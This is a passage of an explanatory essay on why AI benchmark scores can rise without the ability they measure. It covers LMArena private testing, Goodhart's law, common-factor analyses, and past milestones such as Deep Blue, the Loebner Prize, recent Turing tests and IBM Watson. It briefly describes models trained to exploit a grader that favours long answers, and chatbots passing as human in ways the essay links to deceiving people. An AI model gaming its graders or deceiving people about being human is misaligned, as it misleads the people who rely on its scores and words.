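Singh and colleagues also give much larger figures, but these come from a simulation and are hard to rely on. In one place they say that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty adds about 50. LMArena objects that they chose the spread between versions arbitrarily, which seems a fair objection, since the spread largely determines the result. Singh and colleagues also didn't have the scores of Meta's private versions, so nobody can use their work to calculate how much Meta gained.

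New votes gradually remove the effect of luck, as LMArena points out, but they don't remove real differences between versions. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. LMArena's team told The Decoder that if testing helps developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". It is positive for people who share the voters' preferences, but a hospital or a law firm may want something else.

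The model on a leaderboard can differ from the one people can use, and Llama 4 is the clearest documented case. In April 2025 Meta's Maverick model rose to second place on the Arena. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled, because they didn't find it better than some lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released, so people who downloaded the public model didn't necessarily get the qualities voters had liked. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

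The two sides also disagree about whether the site favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that only a few developers knew about. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the site. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Cohere had submitted some of those models for this study.

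The rules dated April 2026 in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still let developers test several versions privately, and Arena still gives them the conversations to help improve their models. But it now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. The new votes help correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that was high because the model was tailored to the voters.

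On a fixed benchmark, no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. If every version's true accuracy on a 400-question test is 80%, the standard error is two percentage points, so the best of 27 versions could be expected to score about 84%. In practice, luck would probably add less, because versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions.

### What goes into the launch table

The developer also chooses which results to put beside its own. In one week around the start of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI announced models and reported scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie warns against reading these scores as a ranking, because the companies didn't test the four models under the same conditions.

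Google and Meta disclosed that they took some of their rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from the rivals' own announcements. Marie doesn't object to this if the test conditions match. But a company may test its new model with its latest harness and the highest effort setting, then compare the result with an older score that a rival's model got with neither. The following scores, all from the same round of announcements, show how much test conditions can affect a score.

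| Model and benchmark | Score reported by Anthropic | Score reported by Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 19.6% | 46.7% |

The models are the same in both columns, so the differences must come from something else, such as the harness, the benchmark version or the time allowed. They don't suggest a simple attempt to make rivals look bad, since Meta reported a far higher AutomationBench score for Anthropic's model than Anthropic did. If a definition of AGI required 50% on that benchmark, Claude Opus 5 would pass using Meta's score and fail badly using Anthropic's.

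### When the test is supposed to mark AGI

A test may attract more of this effort if people believe that passing it means something historic. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that this happened to ARC-AGI. They think it became another benchmark for chasing top scores, with unusually intense press attention, although Chollet and his collaborators wanted it to encourage a wider range of research. They are "somewhat skeptical" that the benchmark's benefits outweigh this. They don't show that the attention came from the AGI label rather than the difficulty of the puzzles, but a company would surely rather announce progress towards AGI than a record on a set of puzzles.

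In its Effective Altruism Forum proposal for an annual AGI benchmarking event, Metaculus acknowledged that developers "may directly optimize for a static benchmark", which makes such tests less useful as measures of generality. The checklists in its own forecasting questions have the same weakness, since anyone can read the conditions years in advance. Metaculus planned to change the event's tasks every year without telling developers beforehand what they would be. It also wanted to rank systems by generality instead of classifying each one as AGI or not.

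One commenter feared that the event would do harm because people are good at "making numbers go up", and a well-publicised score would push developers to make AI more capable sooner. At least three other people connected with the research organisation Rethink Priorities shared the worry, though all with low confidence. Metaculus called the concern important and valid, and said it should not go ahead before carefully considering the consequences and consulting people with no stake in the matter.

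The commenter has most reason to worry if Metaculus's plan works. Developers who know the tasks in advance can put much of their effort into training on leaked questions or close imitations of them, and into picking versions that score well by luck, none of which makes AI much more capable. These methods mostly fail when the tasks are unpredictable, and the surest way to raise the score is then to build a more general system.

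## Why can a score rise without the ability it stands for?

Training can raise a benchmark score with or without raising the ability it stands for, and the score alone doesn't show which has happened. Economists noticed the same problem with policy targets decades before chatbots were tested.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any regular statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That is too strong if taken literally, since a developer who aims for a high score on a good test may also improve the ability it measures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes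 four ways the link between a measure and a goal can break, and all four can happen with benchmarks.

The *regressional* form of Goodhart's law affects every imperfect measure. People who choose the system with the highest score are choosing partly for ability and partly for whatever else raised the score. For example, a developer who publishes the luckiest of 27 equally good versions of a model gets a higher score without having a more capable model.

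In the *extremal* form, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores fails for very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Suppose 5% of the answers in an exam's key are wrong. Among models that score between 40% and 80%, a higher score is a good sign of greater ability. But a model that answered every question correctly would score only 95%, so one that scores 99% must be reproducing mistakes in the key, most likely from memory.

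The *causal* form arises when someone raises the score without improving the ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of an automatic grader that has learned to reward long answers, because informative answers tend to be longer. A developer who trains a model to score well with this grader gets longer answers that are no better.

The *adversarial* form involves someone whose goal differs from the goal of those relying on the measure. Raji and colleagues recall that the Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on the ImageNet test to support its marketing. Baidu wanted a better score to advertise to customers whose own goal was software that recognised images well.

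### A score as ability plus test-specific skill

The regressional form is simple enough to work out exactly. Suppose a system's score S is the sum of its ability A and everything specific to the test, E, which includes both practised tricks and luck:

S = A + E

Suppose also that A and E vary independently from one system to another and that both follow bell curves. The expected ability of a system that scores s is then

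mean(A) + r(s − mean(S)), where r = var(A) / (var(A) + var(E))

and "var" is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This is the usual rule for predicting one quantity from another, in which the slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Because A and E are independent, the covariance of A and S is just var(A), and the variance of S is var(A) + var(E). So r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from variation in ability.

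For example, suppose ability has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and E has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. Then r is 100/125, or 0.8, and a score of 80 implies an expected ability of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74. The other six points are probably test-specific.

Now suppose training adds 15 points of test-specific skill to every system without changing its ability. The mean score rises to 65, and the same score of 80 implies an ability of only 50 + 0.8 × 15 = 62. Anyone who hasn't noticed the change will still estimate the ability at 74.

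If the training had added 15 points of ability instead, the scores would be the same, but an 80 would imply an ability of 65 + 0.8 × 15 = 77. Nobody could tell the two cases apart without a second test that the training hadn't prepared the systems for.

The problem is almost as bad if only half the systems had the extra practice and nobody knows which half. A practised system is about 15 times as likely to score 80 as an unpractised one, so the expected ability of a system that scores 80 is about 63. A developer whose system scored 80 without special practice therefore gets almost no credit for it.

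*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, calls the regressional form the easiest to deal with: "just use Bayes!" The formula above does that, but it only works for someone who knows r and how much the systems have practised. Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate either.

The bell curves can also understate the problem, because they imply that a higher score always means a higher expected ability. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends critically on how common very large errors are. If such errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal.

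Suppose one system in a thousand has memorised the whole answer key and scores 100 regardless of its ability. Someone who picks the top scorer from ten systems will rarely get one of these, and can expect an ability of about 64. Picking from 5,000 systems will almost certainly select one that memorised the key, so the score will be higher but the expected ability will be only 50.

### Effort moves to what people measure

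So far the extra practice has taken nothing away from other work, but developers have limited staff and computing power. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The employee decides how to divide their attention among the tasks, and the burden on them depends on the total attention they give. If the employer pays more for results on one task, the employee moves some attention to it from the others.

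Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right to prefer a fixed wage, even when the test is a good measure of what it covers and teachers respond strongly to incentives. The case for rewarding the part of the job that is easy to measure gets weaker as the rest gets harder to measure.

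An AI developer faces a similar choice when it divides staff time between skills on a benchmark and skills the benchmark omits, such as noticing that a request makes no sense. Suppose it has 100 weeks to divide, and each set of skills is worth the square root of the weeks spent on it. An even split yields 7.1 units of value from each set, or 14.1 in total. Spending all 100 weeks on the benchmark yields 10 units there and none elsewhere. Compared with the even split, the benchmark skills are worth 41% more, but the model as a whole is worth 29% less.

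This example exaggerates the danger, because customers also reward developers and can drop a model that fails at their work. A developer with a growing budget can also improve both sets of skills at once. The incentive to focus on benchmarks is probably strongest where customers can't easily judge a model's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result suggests that these customers should give benchmark scores less weight, though they may be most tempted to rely on them.

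### Why an exam is more informative about a person

Exams work fairly well for people partly because someone who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) notes that when people take a varied set of mental tests, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. Psychologists call this factor *g*, for general intelligence, and it strongly predicts job performance.

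Students also don't have time to memorise every question that might come up, so learning the subject is usually the quickest way to pass. But a model can train on almost every past paper on the internet. A student's exam also samples a much wider education. Someone who passes chemistry has usually handled equipment, followed safety rules and worked with other people, which the written paper doesn't test and a model with the same mark may never have done.

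In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Calculators aren't allowed, so the problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A student who can solve them could almost certainly manage larger numbers with more time. Bean and colleagues warn that language models struggled with larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not have predicted how well they would handle them. Newer models may well have overcome this weakness.

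Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a human test to a model with putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Before comparing scores between two groups, psychologists check for *measurement invariance*, which means that test-takers with the same true level of a trait have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. If a test lacks this property, equal scores don't imply equal ability.

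Comparing a model's score with human scores can be badly misleading, as personality questionnaires show. Many questionnaires word some questions in reverse, so that agreeing raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others. A model that gives the same answer every time can therefore score near the middle of the scale, where the human average also tends to be, and look like an ordinary person without having any consistent personality. Sühr and colleagues' detailed evidence is about personality, so it doesn't establish how misleading exam marks are, but invariance shouldn't be assumed for exams without checking.

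Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, object that a benchmark score mixes a system's capacity with its exposure to the material. Psychologists try to separate the two, because a clever adult who has never studied tax law can fail a tax exam. The objection is serious for anyone who takes a score as a sign of general intelligence. It matters less to an accountant, who doesn't care whether a model answers correctly because it reasons well or because it has read the tax code. She has a problem only if her clients' questions differ from the ones the model has seen.

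### How carefully do researchers check their benchmarks?

These are all problems of construct validity, which benchmark makers often give little attention. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences held up to 2024.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested | 47.8% |
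| Benchmarks with evidence or arguments for their validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks with complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The figure for real-world tasks matters most for predicting usefulness. About 38% of the benchmarks reused questions from human exams or other existing sources, which takes less work than writing new ones, but somebody else chose those questions for another purpose.

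The review assessed what researchers wrote about their benchmarks, and a poorly documented test can still be good. Two reviewers examining the same paper agreed only moderately. The sample also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference. But researchers with good evidence that their benchmarks were valid would probably have mentioned it more often.

A benchmark's validity depends on what people claim its score measures. Bean and colleagues consider the problem set GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, although models did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning.

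In 2021, Raji and colleagues made the broader objection that no finite dataset can measure general ability. The leading "general" benchmarks at the time were ImageNet for vision and GLUE for language. GLUE's creators chose eight or nine tasks from about 30 proposals they had requested from colleagues, partly for practical reasons such as licensing. About 45% of the images in one version of ImageNet came from the United States and only about 1% from China.

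These weaknesses are real, but a benchmark isn't unrepresentative just because it is finite. A poll of 1,000 well-chosen people can represent a whole country. The harder problem is that nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks from which to draw a fair sample. GLUE's tasks, for example, came from the interests of its creators' colleagues.

### The case for a common factor

Different benchmarks rank models in similar orders, which they would not do if each mostly measured skills specific to itself. Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

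This is a strong argument against the view that scores mostly reflect tricks. In the model above, the correlation between two tests' scores is exactly r if the tests measure the same ability and their test-specific parts are equal and independent. A correlation of 0.73 is close to the 0.8 in the worked example, which suggests that most of the difference between models' scores comes from something the tests share.

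Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for that shared element with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. The first component accounts for about half the variation, and every benchmark contributes positively to it. The second is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they do well on computer-based tasks but poorly on vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

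Krakauer found an even stronger first component, which accounted for 90% of the variation across 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Much of this could reflect progress, since older models tend to be worse at everything. But when he removed the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77%. He also cites an earlier study of 591 models in which the figure was 66%. These shares depend on which tests and models go into the analysis, so they don't show that ability is more unified in models than in people.

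Krakauer argues that the common factor is now weakening. In his analysis of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. The second figure is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, it comes from just four models. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, which tends to lower the correlations even if nothing else has changed.

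He also reports that after he removed the common factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence of specialisation. But when five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces the remaining correlations to average roughly −0.25, so the average is not evidence of specialisation. The individual correlations are more interesting, because two tests of difficult reasoning were still positively correlated, as were a test of school arithmetic and one of programming.

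### What the common factor can show about usefulness

Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability affects performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. If a company buys mathematics problems and coding exercises every year, its models' scores in both will rise together even if practice in one never helps with the other.

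The difference matters most for work that no benchmark covers. In the deep world, a model with high scores should also be good at unfamiliar jobs, while in the contingent world it will be good at them only if its developer prepared it for something similar. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' spending on specialised training tasks stronger evidence. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

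The shared element may also include skill at taking tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. Tests of "reasoning" correlated with tests of "knowledge" about as strongly as with each other, so a buyer learns little from the labels. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared subject did. The effect was greatest when another AI model marked the answers. Some models may be better at producing answers that such a marker scores highly, which would raise the correlation between tests without making any model more useful.

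Correlations are also limited because they depend on the differences between models and ignore the overall level of the scores. This matters especially for threshold definitions of AGI. If every developer added 15 points of test-specific skill on every benchmark, the correlations would not change. More models would pass a threshold of 80, but none would be more capable. The common factor is therefore better evidence for ranking models than for showing that any of them has reached a particular level.

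Epoch AI now combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). This reduces the effect of tricks that work on only one test, but no score on the index naturally marks the start of general intelligence. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale.

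Researchers have to compare the common factor with something other than benchmarks to find out whether it predicts usefulness. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares it with demand for 93 versions of AI models. Versions with higher capability scores were in greater demand, and the result was similar with the paper's own index and Epoch AI's. This is encouraging because customers have reasons to avoid models that don't work. But some customers choose a model because of its benchmark scores, so demand isn't a fully independent check.

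Even a good general index can mislead someone choosing a model for a particular job. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its field. A hospital that needs software to read X-rays would do better to test the candidates on its own X-rays.

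## What followed earlier victories over human performance?

Well before language models, machines beat people, or came close, on famous tests in chess, conversation, quiz shows and radiology, but these results led to much less than people expected. Some of the tests left out part of the skill that people cared about. There were also barriers that no test of skill was meant to measure, such as insurance rules and the cost of connecting new software to a hospital's records. A better test can reveal a missing skill, but it can't remove barriers like these.

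### Chess

Many researchers once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer talking about poetry to playing chess.

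On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Hoekenga (2007) traces the effects of that match in *Mind over Machine*. Kasparov had easily beaten an earlier version in 1989. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, write that IBM's team then spent seven years preparing for a return match in 1996, which Kasparov also won. The 1997 result surprised even specialists. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that he told his introductory AI class after the 1996 match that computers would not challenge the best players for many years.

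Deep Blue won mainly by searching through about 200 million positions a second. A chess position offers about 40 possible moves, so looking six moves ahead (three for each player) can involve 40⁶, or about 4.1 billion, sequences. At one position per sequence, Deep Blue could check them all in about 20 seconds, and well-known shortcuts made the search much faster. The board game Go offers up to 361 moves at a time, so looking six moves ahead could involve 361⁶ sequences, which would take the same machine about 128 days. The method that won at chess was therefore close to useless for Go, and even less suited to tasks unlike board games, such as writing poetry.

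John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, thought that trying to win had damaged the science. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed to study heredity. McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that computer chess had developed much as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies. McCarthy (1989) had already complained in a draft paper that chess programming was becoming a sport and a business.

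McCarthy named specific ways of reasoning that chess programs lacked. Early programs, like people, considered only the moves that looked promising. Programmers abandoned this around 1969 because the programs sometimes rejected good moves, and faster computers could examine every move. They also dropped a method from an early Soviet program, which could recognise that a move was bad because a similar move had failed in a similar position. People also divide a board into areas and think about each one separately. On a board four times as wide, McCarthy expected people to play almost as well as usual and programs to be unable to look far ahead.

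Programmers who gave up these methods were hill-climbing, since they kept whatever won more games. The research's funders had little interest in anything besides winning. In the 1970s McCarthy explained to a DARPA manager how a student's chess program contributed to the recognition of complex patterns in general. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student's dissertation not mention DARPA's support.

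Later programs only partly confirmed McCarthy's views. He believed that a machine could play at champion level with far less computation, and wanted tournaments to limit computation strictly. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat a leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. But training it took a lot of computation, on thousands of specialised chips. McCarthy also called it "absolutely necessary" for a Go program to divide up the board. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 without being programmed to divide up the board. It may have learned to do something similar in training, but without the research McCarthy had in mind.

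Chess programs turned out to be very useful for chess. Kasparov has written that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue, and players at every level use such programs to study. No law or insurer prevented their use. The matches measured chess skill well, but Newell, Shaw, Simon and Hofstadter had wrongly assumed that a machine could get that skill only by having many other skills.

### The Loebner Prize

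Conversation looked like a safer test, because it can turn to almost any subject. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, paid for a contest to put Turing's game into practice. It was first held on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who was one of the referees, describes the day in detail in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

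The organisers knew no program of the time could handle free conversation, so they restricted the conversations. Each program's author chose a single topic, and the judges had to stick to it and talk as they would to a stranger, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and made sure none had special expertise in computer science. Each judge ranked the hidden participants from least to most human, then drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. Equipment failures left only two people to compete against six programs, and cut each conversation from about 15 minutes to about seven.

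Joseph Weintraub's program won the $1,500 prize, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. The six programs together passed as human in eight of 60 judgements. Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so his program's nonsensical replies seemed to fit. Three judges thought a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare was a computer, and at least one of them believed no human could know so much.

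After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then suggested asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both. Shieber thought that Weintraub deserved to win for finding such an elegant loophole, but that the prize had no scientific value.

Shieber argued that a prize encourages useful work only if its purpose is clear and its task lies just beyond what existing technology can do. His model was the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959 and won in 1977 by an aircraft that flew a half-mile figure of eight. Engineers already understood the underlying science in 1959, so they could win by combining existing knowledge.

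For contrast, he imagined a prize for human-powered flight founded in 1492, with a yearly contest and a compulsory award. A clever man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Nobody can invent the wing in the year before the next one, so everybody builds bigger springs. After 25 years, anatomy and the study of birds have advanced a lot, but none of that work helps anyone jump higher, and the head of the prize committee announces that there has been little progress.

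The director of the Loebner contest said there had been little progress since ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that mostly turned people's statements back into questions. Weintraub won again with the same strategy in the second contest, in 1992.

In *Why a Loebner Prize*, Loebner replied that an annual award leaves people time for long-term work, because there will always be another prize next year. He added that a serious effort to fly with springs might have produced better springs and made coach travel more comfortable. Research does sometimes produce useful accidents. But his first point doesn't answer the objection, because someone who spent ten years developing a wing would win nothing for the first nine, while the people making springs would win a prize every year.

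The later contests support Shieber. In 1995 the organisers lifted the restrictions on topics and chose judges who all worked in or around the computer industry. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997) reports that the programs did considerably worse, but Weintraub's still came first. It beat a program by Thomas Whalen, who was really interested in software that answers questions about a subject. To keep the conversation narrow, Whalen had his program pose as a cleaner who read no newspapers and missed evening television because he worked nights. Whalen blamed his defeat on refusing to use irrelevant replies, which were Weintraub's speciality. Hutchens won the 1996 contest with what he called "nothing more than glorious hacks".

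*The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) described the prize's three levels. The best program each year won the bronze medal and $2,000, regardless of quality. To win the silver medal and $25,000, a program had to fool half the judges in a text conversation, and half of the panel would now be AI experts. The gold medal and $100,000 required it to deal with sights and sounds as well. Nobody ever won silver or gold. One of the better results came in 2008, when Elbot fooled three of 12 judges. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku took first place in five of the last seven contests.

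The chatbots people now use every day are based on language models and owe little to the Loebner Prize, roughly as Shieber predicted. But he was probably too dismissive of narrower competitions. He complained that entrants in a DARPA contest on extracting information from text relied increasingly on engineering tricks such as spotting keywords. Yet today's language models developed partly from the statistical methods that flourished in DARPA's speech and language evaluations.

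### What recent Turing tests have settled

The Loebner Prize ended just before programs became good enough to have a chance at its silver medal. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, reported that a language model had passed a three-person version of the test, in a study since published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, nearly 500 people took part. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, then decided which was the person. Most conversations lasted five minutes, and a replication allowed 15.

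Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character with a particular way of talking, and 36% of the time without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, which Jones and Bergen included for comparison, 23% of the time.

If interrogators could see no difference, they would choose the model as the human about half the time. They chose it 73% of the time, so they did notice differences but misread them. Bergen explained that the models succeeded by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make, not by displaying their knowledge. He now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems, which differs from the intelligence Turing had in mind.

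Other experiments have given very different results. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tried to follow Turing's 1950 description closely. They set no time limit and also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman, for comparison. In 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, all but one interrogator identified the machine. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a test in Finnish in May 2026, also with no time limit. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on, but it passed. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a much larger and easier test, in which over 1.5 million players each chatted for two minutes with a person or a bot.

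| Test | Model | Time allowed | How people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego, with a character to play | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 27% identified the machine |
| UC San Diego, without one | GPT-4.5 | 5 minutes | 64% identified the machine |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 36 of 37 identified the machine |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | No limit | 47% right, 44% wrong, 8% undecided |
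| Test cited in *Who are you?* | Several | 2 minutes | Right in 60% of games against a bot |

Time is only one possible reason for the difference between the two 2025 studies. Temtsin and colleagues used an older model and told it to reply formally and in no more than two sentences, which is unusual for a student in a chat. The San Diego results show how much such instructions matter.

The Finnish result favours the model but is less decisive than it looks. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if judges did not do significantly better than chance. With only 36 games, the experiment could easily miss a real difference, and its data are compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. Judges also asked only about five questions each, even though some games lasted more than an hour. Many took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, but judgements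 based on language were wrong more often than right. Judges did better when they asked about personal experience or probed for known weaknesses of language models.

The Finnish experiment weakens one of Bergen's conclusions. He suggested that models can seem human but may not be able to work out how to do so, since GPT-4.5 did so badly without a character to play. Segersven and Henttonen gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game as the human players and had it write its own instructions. They added only a rule that its answers should be about as long as the person's.

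These experiments show that a well-instructed model can pass for a person in a short conversation with someone without special training. They don't show how it would do against experts who know its weaknesses and have two hours, as the harder Metaculus questions require. They also don't show that it can do a person's job. Passing as human is most valuable to people who want to deceive, and Bergen worries about bots that talk people into handing over their social security numbers. Most businesses don't need the skill, and the law sometimes forbids them to use it. Since 2019, California has banned companies from using undisclosed bots to mislead people into buying things.

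### IBM Watson

IBM had a definite business in mind when it followed Deep Blue with Watson, a system built to play the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* The show's clues are full of puns and indirect references, so a contestant has to work out what a clue means before looking for the answer. Watson used more than 100 techniques to analyse a clue, propose answers and weigh the evidence for each. It pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in its best answer was high enough. In February 2011 it played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions, over two games and finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

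The day after the final broadcast, IBM announced a partnership to develop Watson for doctors and said it expected the first commercial products within two years. The idea was attractive because no doctor can read everything published about cancer, and Watson had just shown that it could search a huge library in seconds.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began a project with IBM in 2012 to build an adviser for cancer doctors, starting with leukaemia. By the time University of Texas auditors examined it in 2016, it had cost about $62 million, including about $39 million for IBM and $23 million for the consultancy PwC. Doctors had never used it to treat patients outside pilot tests. The auditors criticised how the hospital had awarded and managed the contracts, and said they were not judging whether the technology worked. The hospital had also switched to a new electronic patient records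 system, and nobody had updated the adviser to work with it. The audit is much better evidence of bad management than of a failure in the technology, although the project is often cited as proof that IBM's Watson couldn't do medicine.

The evidence against the technology itself comes mainly from another product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and sold to hospitals around the world. In 2018 the medical news site STAT published details of internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect treatment advice. In one test, which used an invented lung cancer patient with severe bleeding, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. There was no report that the system had harmed anyone. According to the documents, the errors came from the system's training, which had relied on a small number of invented cases and a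 few specialists' preferences instead of real patients' records.

Some hospitals reported better results. At Manipal Hospitals in India, Watson's advice matched the specialists' in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. This shows that the advice was usually reasonable, but a hospital gains little from advice its specialists would have given anyway, and the study didn't test whether patients did any better.

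Cancer doctors need many skills that *Jeopardy!* did not test. Each clue has one accepted answer, which someone has usually written down, and a contestant who isn't sure can keep quiet. A patient's notes are full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions. The best treatment may depend on what the patient can tolerate, and specialists often disagree about it, but a doctor still has to recommend something. The contracts and the change of record system were separate problems that would have hurt the project even if the system's advice had been excellent.

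IBM spent about $4 billion buying health data companies, then in January 2022 agreed to sell most of the business to an investment firm, reportedly for just over $1 billion. Watson had more success with a narrower task that was closer to the quiz. Researchers at the University of North Carolina used it to search the medical literature for treatments or trials that matched the mutations in 1,018 patients' tumours. In 323 of these patients, Watson found potentially useful mutations that the hospital's panel of experts had not flagged, in many cases because the relevant research was very recent. This result also doesn't prove that the patients lived longer, but it does show that Watson could find relevant papers.

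### Radiology

Interpreting X-rays and other scans looked much easier to automate than choosing cancer treatments, because the images are digital, the task is to pick out patterns in them, and researchers can compare a model's answers with those of experts. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks used for this work, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected neural networks to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

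A year later, researchers at Stanford announced CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, and reported that it detected pneumonia better than radiologists. They tested it on 420 X-rays using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed cases and false alarms. CheXNet scored 0.435, and four radiologists averaged 0.387. Both scores are low, largely because the radiologists often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia. The radiologists also saw only a single front view and no medical history, so they lacked information they would normally use.

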